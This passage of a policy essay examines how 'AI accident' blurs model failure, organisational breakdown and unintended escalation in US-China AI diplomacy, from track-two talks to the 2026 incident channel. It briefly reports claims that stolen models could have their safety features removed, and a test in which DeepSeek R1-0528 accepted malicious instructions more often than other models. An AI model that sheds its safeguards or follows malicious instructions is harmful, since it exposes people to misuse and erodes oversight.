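In Sisson's model, the other country then sees what a military platform did but not why, as Horowitz and Scharre also argued. Sisson conceded that nobody has an accepted way to estimate how likely such crises are. She suggested that the two governments could instead rank dangers by the number of ways each might happen, or by how soon the technology would be ready for use.

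In his published reply, Kahl proposed negotiating a joint classification of failure modes and incidents, agreed definitions of Sisson's four kinds of government use, advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces, and standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects. He explained that this would be hard because an outsider can rarely tell a drone that runs AI software from one that does not, and a military that opens its systems to show whether they use AI may expose weaknesses.

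The two Chinese replies differed. Sun Chenghao wanted detailed error logs and crisis channels with technical means to distinguish a genuine system failure from a hostile act. This is the most ambitious idea in the paper because it addresses how a malfunction becomes a crisis. Kahl's point about secrecy also weakens this idea the most, because the country whose system failed would have to hand over evidence during a crisis. Sun doubted that machine failures alone start many crises and thought misread intentions mattered more.

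Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, described the competition as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Xiao called rebuilding basic trust the only viable path forward, whereas American advocates of talking about accidents had hoped the two countries could cooperate despite distrust. But Xiao welcomed a technical discussion like Sisson's as a starting point, so the disagreement is mostly about how far such a discussion can go before political differences limit it.

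In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an American participant says the dialogue's aim in July 2026 was to lower the risk of "unintended conflict". The talks were still mainly about escalation after seven years of work on terminology.

### After the balloon

In early February 2023, a Chinese high-altitude balloon crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. The United States called it a surveillance craft. China said it was a civilian airship that had entered American airspace unintentionally because of force majeure. After the shootdown, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, but China declined.

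A month later, the South China Morning Post's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), a commentary from CNAS, used the balloon episode to argue for confidence-building measures on military AI. It notes that balloons are a 200-year-old technology and that AI brings new risks. The commentary says the balloon highlighted "the risk of accidents and miscalculation", using "accidents" to mean events that might start a crisis. Its next sentences say that AI itself "can lead to accidents or humans overtrusting in machines", where "accidents" means model failures and overtrusting is a mistake by the people in charge. CNAS (2022) had similarly gone from discussing AI's fragility to discussing weapons that might mistake a routine incident for an attack.

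The commentary also compares armies with Microsoft and Google, which it describes as having rushed out their chatbots under competitive pressure. It recommends that the United States and China go beyond unilateral statements and develop measures together.

The balloon is a more awkward example than the commentary suggests, because Beijing said it was an accident and Washington did not accept that explanation. Better technology would not have settled the dispute, which was about the balloon's purpose, and neither would a phone line that one side chose not to answer. If an AI-controlled Chinese aircraft had strayed in the same way, American officials would have had to consider one more possible explanation, with no better way to check it.

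### Drexel and Kelley turn the word around

Less than three months after that commentary, two other CNAS researchers used accidents to criticize China. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs, Drexel and Kelley (2023) argued that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China". They began with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and a secretive government caused the Cold War's worst nuclear disaster while the superpowers were worrying about missiles.

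Their argument has four parts:

- **Attitudes.** In a 2022 Ipsos survey nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans.
- **Forgotten disasters.** American accidents lead to publicity and often to new rules. Chinese censors suppress the news, so the public cannot demand change. Drexel and Kelley called this "disaster amnesia" and pointed to the high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011, after which the authorities buried the wreckage.
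- **Haste.** Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a challenger usually takes more risks than the country it is trying to overtake.
- **Crisis management.** Local officials hide bad news to protect their careers. Drexel and Kelley described years of cover-up after contaminated blood spread HIV in the 1990s, about four months of concealment of SARS from 2002, and critical weeks lost at the start of COVID-19.

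Sagan had found organizational breakdown in commands that hid near misses from their superiors, and Drexel and Kelley described a political system that rewards the same behaviour across a whole state. Their evidence is strongest on epidemics, where concealment plainly helped outbreaks grow and cross borders. Although they did not develop the point, their evidence also bears on escalation, because a government that does not learn of a malfunction in time cannot explain it to anyone else.

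Some of Drexel and Kelley's other examples, such as the one-child policy and He Jiankui's editing of the genes of human embryos, were deliberate acts rather than accidents. A survey of the public is weak evidence of how carefully Chinese engineers test a model. They also set a long list of Chinese disasters beside American cases chosen mainly to show that Americans learn from disasters. They acknowledged that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis, and that the United States, as the leader in new capabilities, faced "a high risk of costly failures".

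They anticipated two objections. China was comparatively willing to regulate AI, but they thought many of its rules existed to keep companies obedient and suppress unwelcome information. China also trailed the United States in the most advanced systems, but its companies could copy or steal American models, alter them and remove their safety features.

In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel said America was in its *Black Mirror* phase, after the dark television series about technology, while China was still in its *Star Trek* phase. Kelley thought few people in China spoke publicly about AI's dangers because officials had harassed and detained people who warned of earlier health crises. She also asked whether Beijing's support for international standards was "all for show."

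Because of that suspicion, they recommended restricting the flow of easily weaponized research to China, monitoring advanced laboratories around the world, and planning for failures that spill over borders. Drexel told Webster that limits on chip exports were a step in the right direction. They also favoured global safety standards, though Drexel did not expect China to keep to them without solid verification.

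Their premises could also support the opposite policy. If the worst AI disaster is likely to begin in China and Beijing is likely to hide it, Americans have much to gain from any arrangement that would warn them sooner. Drexel and Kelley would presumably answer that China already belonged to such an arrangement when, by their account, it lied to the World Health Organization in the first weeks of COVID-19. The dispute depends on whether Beijing would report a frightening failure when silence seemed safer, and neither article offers evidence of how it would act after an AI failure.

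### What Chinese safety work shows

No one seems to have published a point-by-point reply to Drexel and Kelley, but later research complicates their picture. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes Chinese rules for algorithms and chatbots as among the earliest and most detailed in the world, so it is hard to call them simply lax. Drexel and Kelley's objection still has some force, because a company can comply carefully with a rule about content without learning whether its model fails safely.

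The Carnegie Endowment (2024) went further, reporting that China's AI community had significantly changed how it discussed safety over two years. Before then, it was unclear whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western researchers' fears of catastrophe. Even Drexel acknowledged signs of a budding safety consciousness in the 2024 CNAS report on catastrophes. Much of this came after the Foreign Affairs article, so it does not prove that the article was wrong when it appeared.

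Some of the new concern took institutional form in the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) described it as a counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. They took a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership. But the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) summary of the paper adds that the government probably supported the group mainly to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was innovation. So Kelley's suspicion about the motive was partly right. Even so, an institution founded partly for prestige can do useful work and give foreign experts someone to contact.

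Product tests are less encouraging. According to US government research, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. This is evidence against the view that Chinese developers had caught up on safeguards. But because it concerns misuse, it is of little help in predicting how a Chinese system would behave when nobody is trying to abuse it, or how officials would react if it failed.

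### *Shigu*, *yiwai* and *shikong*

American proposals assumed that "accident" would mean the same thing to a Chinese delegation. But an interpreter might choose any of several Chinese words, which differ in what they imply about blame.

*Shigu* (事故) is the Chinese word for accidents in factories and mines and on roads. The State Council's 2007 rules on workplace accidents grade them by deaths, injuries and economic loss, and one that kills between 10 and 29 people is a *zhongda shigu*, a major accident. The rules require investigators to establish the cause and who was responsible, and they forbid anyone to delay, falsify or conceal a report. The cover-ups that Drexel and Kelley described would therefore break Chinese law if they involved workplace accidents.

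The word raises the same expectations in writing on AI. In June 2026 a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, wrote in Global Times that after a *zhongda shigu* the authorities must quickly determine who is liable, repair the harm and punish those responsible. He also wanted leading developers to publish standardised safety reports and outside bodies to check them. He warned of a "Chernobyl moment", the comparison Drexel and Kelley had used, but applied it to the whole industry. He thought that people underestimated misuse and that safety could not depend on an American plan alone.

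*Yiwai* (意外) means something unexpected, and the word appears in the Chinese name for personal accident insurance. Chinese lawyers use *yiwai shijian* for harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen. Under Article 16 of China's criminal law, neither such harm nor harm from a cause nobody could resist is a crime. Beijing attributed the balloon incident to force majeure, which falls under the second exemption. Calling an event *yiwai* therefore tends to excuse the people involved, whereas calling it *shigu* leads to a search for whoever was at fault.

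*Shikong* (失控) means loss of control, whether of a car, a crowd, an AI system or a crisis. China's 2025 AI safety governance framework made it a principle to prevent loss of control of AI systems. An English-language essay in China-US Focus uses "loss of control and escalation" to describe an isolated incident growing into a military confrontation on a fast-moving battlefield. The phrase can therefore mean model failure or unintended escalation, depending on the context.

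"Safety" has a related problem, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A Chinese official can therefore place a faulty model, a cyberattack and a threat to public order under one heading. In their 2020 op-ed for CSET, Imbrie and Kania noted that the Chinese approach covered both the "controllability" of AI systems and their effect on social stability.

These distinctions are clear in law and ordinary speech, but it is less clear whether Chinese writers on AI observe them. The evidence, especially for *yiwai*, comes from outside AI policy. Still, a Chinese official who hears a proposal to discuss *shigu* might reasonably expect foreigners to ask who was at fault. The term "loss of control" would be easier to accept, as long as both sides specified what was out of control.

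### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) mentions the talks but not the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one and noted that neither government had made clear what the talks would cover.

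At Woodside, Biden used the word "accidental" about conflict more broadly, promising to manage competition so that it did not become "conflict or accidental conflict" (Washington Times, 2023). The White House account covers that danger separately from AI safety, in a passage where the two leaders welcome the return of talks between their militaries and of calls between theater commanders. AI safety and accidental war therefore began on separate diplomatic tracks.

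The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House, the American delegation came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese delegation included the foreign, science and industry ministries, the main economic planning agency, the internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry. The stated subject was AI "risk and safety", and The Hill's *US labels AI talks with China ‘constructive’* reports that the Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The meeting therefore concerned model failure and misuse more than unintended escalation.

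Two days later, *Putin and Xi plot sanction resistance* (Kine, 2024) quoted Jacob Stokes of CNAS, who said that a civilian AI system could accidentally do "something disastrous", such as shutting down a power grid or moving a satellite into a collision. The satellite collision makes a better case for shared interest than most military examples, because the debris could hit any country's satellites.

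In Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents finally agreed on something specific, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI. This time the official Chinese summary repeated the nuclear point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called the nuclear statement the first of its kind by the two countries. He too linked "mistake and miscalculation" to military communication and treated AI as a separate area of progress.

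The nuclear statement addresses unintended escalation caused by a machine's error leading directly to a launch. Unintended escalation could still occur if the person deciding whether to launch trusts faulty information, as the Patriot operator in Kuwait did.

| Step | What the two sides addressed | Nearest sense of "accident" | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI, on the American account | Model failure, loosely | Which risks, and any link to military channels |
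| Geneva, May 2024 | AI risk and safety, and misuse | Model failure | Military use, to judge by the delegations |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Unintended escalation | Errors in the information that people receive |

None of the three public passages on AI contains the word "accident", and none deals with organizational breakdown.

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, later explained how hard it had been to negotiate even the Lima sentence. Hardly any reasonable person wants to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but this shared interest was not enough to make agreement easy, and the negotiations took more than a year. Sullivan wrote that Chinese officials were inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would put some distance between Beijing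 and Moscow. Sullivan had reason to stress the difficulty of something he helped to achieve, but CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) also refers to a year of "grinding diplomacy".

Sullivan's account suggests that the original argument overlooked the drawbacks of making a public promise about accidental nuclear launches. Neither country would benefit from such a launch, but the promise can disadvantage one more than the other. Sullivan also conceded that the Geneva meeting had produced no significant results, though he valued that it took place and that the two sides identified areas for further work.

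Sullivan distinguished between several dangers that earlier proposals had called accidents: military AI that inadvertently triggers a conflict, automated trading that crashes a market, and a powerful system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. He thought AI was harder to manage than nuclear arms, partly because inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms, and partly because competing private companies build most American AI. An agreement between two militaries would not cover those companies.

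*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two governments held no official AI dialogue between Geneva and May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start one. They added an incident channel that September. In July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed expecting less from shared interest. It considered binding agreements with strong enforcement probably out of reach, and argued that each country would reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other did. That is plausible for a faulty model that a company can test at home, but less so for two autonomous ships that meet in a disputed strait, since neither navy can make that encounter safe alone.

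## What confusion followed from using one word for three things?

Writers who used "AI accident" for model failure, organizational breakdown and unintended escalation made some weak arguments and proposed some remedies that addressed only part of the danger. People also argued about whether calling something an accident excuses those who should have known better. It is much harder to show that the ambiguity damaged any policy.

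### From biased hiring to a mistaken attack

The clearest example is an April 2022 commentary in Foreign Policy by Ryan Fedasiuk, who wanted Washington and Beijing to reduce the "existential threats posed by AI accidents". CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) reproduces the commentary's opening, and CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* names Fedasiuk as the author.

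He started by saying that machine learning breaks easily even in ideal conditions. As evidence, he cited more than 1,200 reports of AI causing problems, from self-driving car accidents to racially biased hiring. He thought the risk was tolerable when little is at stake, as with a dull film recommendation. He expected accidents to be more likely and more serious in military settings, where there is more pressure and less information. His example was a weapon system on high alert that mistakes a routine incident for an attack and responds automatically.

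The reports support the modest conclusion that if AI systems often fail in civilian use, military ones will probably fail too. But a biased hiring program doesn't help predict how a foreign commander would interpret an unexpected missile, or whether leaders could still stop the escalation.

Fedasiuk had better evidence for this part of the argument. He pointed out that human judgement had prevented disaster in some of the Cold War's most dangerous false alarms, and that shipboard defence systems, unlike nuclear forces, do not require a human decision. Both facts concern warnings and weapons, and his case would be nearly as strong without the 1,200 reports. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had been more careful about reasoning from small accidents to larger ones. They called small accidents a "very concrete threat" but wrote that the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge.

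### What the 1,200 reports were

Fedasiuk credited the count to the Global Partnership on AI and said it had been logging reports since 2017, but that intergovernmental group dates only from 2020. The wording he quoted appears in *AI Incident Database*, a page from the Partnership on AI, a separate nonprofit funded by technology companies. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), the database opened to the public in November 2020. The mix-up doesn't change the argument, but it makes a crowdsourced collection of mostly press articles sound like an official count.

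More importantly, the figure counts reports, not events. When the database launched, its 1,174 articles covered only 77 incidents, according to The Batch's *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes alone accounted for 18 reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) treated the number of reports partly as a measure of public interest, since a damaging or sensational failure attracts more coverage. The editors had indexed just over 300 incidents by late 2022, and the total did not pass 1,200 until 2025.

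The editors also defined an incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. They counted software that does not learn, such as the 737 MAX's flight controls, as AI. Zachary Arnold, who later wrote the CSET brief on AI accidents with Toner, helped draft the first version of the definition. McGregor noted that in aviation an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" only makes an accident much more likely. Biased hiring would not count as an accident by that standard.

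Some of the most relevant reports did not qualify for the database. By 2022 the editors had received at least nine about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but they held these back until someone could document a misidentification. A database that depends on the press will contain even less about failures that armed forces keep secret.

The count also cannot show how likely a failure is, because nobody knows how many times people used the same systems without trouble. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) warned in *From Incidents to Insights* that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. Fedasiuk's claim that accidents would become more likely in war may well be right, but it needs other evidence.

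His readers repeated the phrase but left out the count. CSIS repeated the line about existential threats a month later. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, changed it to "escalatory risks posed by AI accidents". This wording is more exact because it treats the accident as the cause and escalation as the danger, but Jones still moved directly from biased hiring to AI weapons.

Another commentary, without citing any numbers, conflated unintended war with a loss of control over systems. Lyons (2026), in *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing*, wrote that the risk was not deliberate war but "systems behaving in ways neither side fully controls". However, a government can start an unintended war by misjudging its rival even when its own systems work as intended.

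### One collision with three possible causes

In May 2026 CNAS (2026) asked what happens when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. The answer depends on why they collided.

| Why the ships collided | What might prevent another collision | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| One ship's software misjudged the distance | Better testing and better software | A phone call afterwards |
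| A navy cut sea trials short to meet a deadline | An official with the power to delay deployment | A hotline between the two capitals |
| Each ship followed its program and expected the other to give way | Agreed rules for encounters | Testing each ship separately |

Better testing cannot prevent a misunderstanding about a system that works as intended. Suppose a ship's defences shoot down any unidentified drone that comes within a mile. They destroy a foreign reconnaissance drone, as the ship's commanders intended, but the other government thought a mile was a normal distance and sees an unprovoked attack. More tests would not reveal this problem, because they check whether the ship behaves as its owner intends, not as a foreign government expects. Testing could even make a later dispute harder to settle, because a country that has convinced everyone its weapons are reliable will struggle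 to persuade them that one has malfunctioned. Announcing the one-mile rule beforehand would do more to prevent the misunderstanding.

Testing American systems also doesn't make other countries' systems safer. Gregory Allen, who had directed strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote for CSIS that even if the United States eliminated AI accidents in its own forces, a Chinese warning system could still falsely report an American surprise attack. China might then strike in what it believed was retaliation.

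A hotline does not fix a rushed test programme. Suppose a navy skips half its trials to get autonomous ships to sea before a rival, and one of them fires on a fishing boat. A quick call might convince the other government that nobody ordered the shot, but the remaining ships would still have the same poorly tested software. If the testers never learned when the software fails, the officer making the call will not be able to explain why the ship fired. After a second incident, the other government would have good reason to doubt the claim that nobody ordered the attacks.

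The existing hotlines had no such purpose. War on the Rocks quotes the April 1998 announcement of a secure telephone link between the American and Chinese presidents, meant to help them talk "rapidly, directly and candidly". In 2008 the two countries agreed on a similar link between their defence establishments.

Ruhl's Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) came closer to separating the problems. It distinguished accidents from what might happen if AI speeds up war until people lose control of it. A hotline suits a single accident much better than fighting at machine speed, which may be over before anyone can call.

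Fedasiuk's remedies fit the danger he cared most about. As Jones summarised them, each country should clarify its processes and principles for AI, and the two should set up crisis channels between their leaders and between their militaries. Each should also promise never to let an AI system that keeps learning during use decide on a nuclear launch. These are sensible measures against unintended war, though the last would not cover a system that finished learning before deployment and then misread a radar signal. None of them would help a job applicant rejected by a biased program, even though he used such a case as evidence.

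### Does the word excuse anyone?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to describing existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in these terms. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them, as he thought they would with any technology that can seriously harm outsiders. Calling the result an accident, he argued, absolves people who "should have known better". He thought "misuse" was wrong too, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people accept some risk to everyone else in return for a large benefit to themselves. He added later that he objected mainly to dividing all the risks between these two words.

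Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that when a company deploys a product, "accident" sounds more like an accusation. People call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" suggested instead that nobody in particular had done wrong. He agreed with Krueger that in other contexts "accident" makes people sound blameless.

Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that people would then think developers only needed to be more careful, and would ignore the incentives to be careless. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made much the same objection in 2019, when they argued that the accident category focuses attention too narrowly on the engineer. Critics have faulted the word "accident" for excusing engineers and also for blaming them too much.

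Other commenters showed that usage varies by field. Olivier Coutu wrote that people in road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that a crash was nobody's fault. Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. He still found Coutu's reading odd, but he later accepted that some listeners hear the word that way and said he would try to add a brief clarification.

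Written definitions disagree as well. Amodei and colleagues tied accidents to poor design, which leaves room for fault, and said accidents could cause a "justified" loss of trust in automated systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures that occur even though developers mean well and follow reasonable safety practices. It also warns that a "move fast and break things" culture conflicts with the testing needed to prevent accidents. But a company with that culture is hardly following reasonable safety practices, so the harm it causes would fall outside the definition, which supports Krueger's complaint.

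The word "unintended" causes similar confusion because it does not specify whose intention counts. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned expert survey, for discussing malfunctions that cause harm even though the user intended none. A user may be unable to foresee a malfunction that the developer could easily have foreseen. The Pentagon's AI principles have the same ambiguity.

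Liability specialists seem less troubled by the word "accident". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contrasts accidents with intentional attacks and misuse, and one of its examples of an accident is a waste plant that regularly leaks small amounts of toxins, even though a regular leak is foreseeable. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) explains that an American company with no safeguards could be liable if its model failed and hurt someone, while a company that followed best practice might escape liability if users got around its safeguards. In both cases, liability depends on what the company did, whatever people call the event.

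Changing the word would probably not produce much accountability by itself. The database uses the neutral term "incident", yet Richards and colleagues found formal responses to only 48 of 962 incidents. Many incidents in which a large technology company both built and used the system drew few or no responses. The strongest demands for action, including new laws, followed incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes. The true number may be higher than 48, because the database relies on news reports and its editors began tagging responses only in 2023. Still, the pattern suggests that accountability depends more on who was hurt and who built the system than on vocabulary.

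Incident records could, however, make ignorance a weaker excuse. The AI Incident Database describes AI failures as "unforeseen", but McGregor argued that once people list and share bad outcomes, companies can no longer proceed in ignorance of them.

People can also blame the human in the loop, as Maas had warned. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Uber's safety driver as an example, and adds that developers often treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety.

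Shah's argument is stronger for disasters that have already happened, because investigators can name a company and examine its decisions. Krueger's is stronger for predicted disasters, where there is no one to name yet and "accident risk" can easily sound like bad luck.

### The case for a vague word

Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Krueger's post, thought "accident risk" might be useful because it is vague. He wrote that if safety advocates spoke of "recklessness risk", a researcher who did not feel reckless would decide the warning was about somebody else. Sharkey had also valued a word that people with very different fears could share. Bensinger's main complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

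The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of cooperation an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It is most useful when the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments accepted in 1948 without a shared philosophy of rights. Scholars of AI policy have suggested that people worried about present harms and people worried about far more powerful future systems could cooperate in the same way. For instance, both groups might support incident reporting, the first to prevent car crashes and the second to prevent a catastrophe.

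The incident database shows that this can work. It used a broad definition to collect cases, which others could then classify more precisely. The Partnership on AI's members often hold directly opposed views, so McGregor let organizations add their own classifications instead of making everyone accept one. CSET added its own, as did MIT, whose *How is AI harming us?* sorts 1,600 incidents by cause, harm and severity.

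The vague definition was good enough to start a collection, but the editors had to make it more precise as difficult cases arrived. Reports that did not meet the criteria piled up in their queue, and in 2022 McGregor and colleagues proposed a separate category, "issues", for harms that had yet to occur or be detected. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and still found patterns among them that were structurally ambiguous.

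Some evidence suggests that security language also helps to build a coalition. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* explains why the funder supported CNAS's work. Founders Pledge thought officials might find military AI easier to act on than AI safety in general, because military AI bears on national security. A CNAS workshop brought together people from the Pentagon, the State Department, AI laboratories and universities. But Founders Pledge was assessing its own grant, and "military AI" is a narrower subject than "AI accidents", so this is only weak evidence that a vague term helps.

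Agreement between people with different motives is most useful when it concerns a definite measure, such as a certification scheme with specified tests. If they agree only that AI should be developed responsibly, they have hidden their differences and still have nothing to carry out. The broad word "accident" therefore worked fairly well in Arnold and Toner's proposals for incident reports and a national testbed. It worked less well in the 2023 Political Declaration, whose signatories promised to minimise accidents without agreeing on what counted as one.

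The coalition may also split when money is short. If a government can pay for only a testbed or regular talks with a rival military, people worried about faulty cars and people worried about war will disagree about which to fund. And an early agreement can end a debate that might have led both groups to a better policy.

Governments can also find common ground by being specific. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that policymakers in very different political systems keep returning to the same four dangers, beginning with cyber escalation. It also cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Both sides can understand that aim without a broad word like "accident".

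### Did any policy fail because of the word?

The failed attempts at US-China talks aren't evidence of confusion over the word, because by Allen's account the two sides never discussed the subject. He wrote that while he was at the Pentagon, it twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing AI risks, and both times the Chinese side refused to put the subject on the agenda. His is an American account of a private exchange, though he was in a good position to know.

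Later explanations do not cite the word as a cause either. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) points to growing competition, different priorities and disagreement over the role of the United Nations. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) ran under a summary that said previous dialogues had "ended in failure". The best evidence of harm is still the Brookings and Tsinghua delegates' complaint that a lack of definitions made it hard to understand each other precisely. But their talks were unofficial, and the complaint was about AI terms in general.

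Definitions can do political damage. Fedasiuk reported that American observers doubted China was serious about limiting autonomous weapons, because China wanted to ban only weapons that nobody can recall and that kill indiscriminately. Retired Chinese officers told him that they saw the Pentagon's AI principles as a bad-faith way to avoid multilateral limits. The Americans thought China's definition was too narrow, but it was a definition of weapons, not accidents.

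The ambiguity was also unlikely to affect American weapons programmes, because the Pentagon defines its own terms for mishaps and unintended engagements. No one appears to have shown that a government misapplied the Political Declaration because the document left "accidents" undefined.

Better proof that the ambiguity harmed policy would be a government that paid for model testing, believed it had dealt with accidental war, and so neglected contact with its rivals. Arnold and Toner's recommendations lean toward testing, but they were only recommendations, and the National Security Commission on AI called for both testing and talks in the same year. Governments keep most records of their negotiations and budget disputes secret, so such a failure could have gone unnoticed. On the public evidence, the ambiguity weakened arguments and confused some proposals, but no policy clearly went wrong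 because of it. The risk would be greater in an agreement that required one government to notify another after an "accident", since the two could honestly disagree about whether one had happened.

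## What would Washington and Beijing report to each other?

On 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up nearly the same kind of arrangement, but for AI "incidents" instead of "accidents". Neither government has published a definition of "incident". The new channel will therefore test the terminology in practice, because officials will eventually have to decide whether to report a particular event through it.

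### What the two governments agreed

Washington announced the agreement at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

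China's version is nearly identical to the American one. The State Council's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the slightly broader phrase "AI-related incidents".

The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" when describing "the applicable emerging technologies". The Chinese foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump had proposed the new name because he disliked the old one, so the new name probably doesn't change what the channel covers. But superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude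 a drone that fires on the wrong ship. The word "applicable" also leaves it unclear whether older automation such as Patriot or Aegis counts.

The channel appears to rest on these parallel statements. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, and that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement".

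None of the published texts specifies what would trigger a report, who would send or receive it, or how soon it would be due. Nearly eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said the consensus on AI came out of trade talks held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. It said Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead those talks, would establish the dialogue, and that the two sides had already held a first session.

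Trade officials regularly deal with technology companies, so they are a reasonable choice if the incidents involve commercial software. They make much less sense for a collision between two uncrewed warships in a disputed strait, which the defence ministries would hear about first. Nobody has explained publicly whether the news would then go through this channel.

### Bessent's speech and the November exchange

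In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command.

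"Serious" and "promptly" are the closest either government has come to saying which incidents should be reported and how soon, and he apparently defined neither word. EconoTimes summarised him as wanting each side to warn about incidents involving "its models". If that is what he meant, the country whose system caused an incident would report it to the country affected.

Bessent had earlier suggested a wider scope. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he thought future talks might cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The first is close to model failure, and the second is misuse. Much of the public detail comes from the American side. An essay from Tsinghua CISS complained that Beijing had not yet set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left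 the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. VOA had expected it around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weaker source, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not list any. It adds that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

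The leaders' conversation may have been meant as the exchange. Before they met, the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described their meeting as an occasion for AI safety talks. But no statement published by late November shows that the Bessent–He dialogue met again or that anyone defined an incident.

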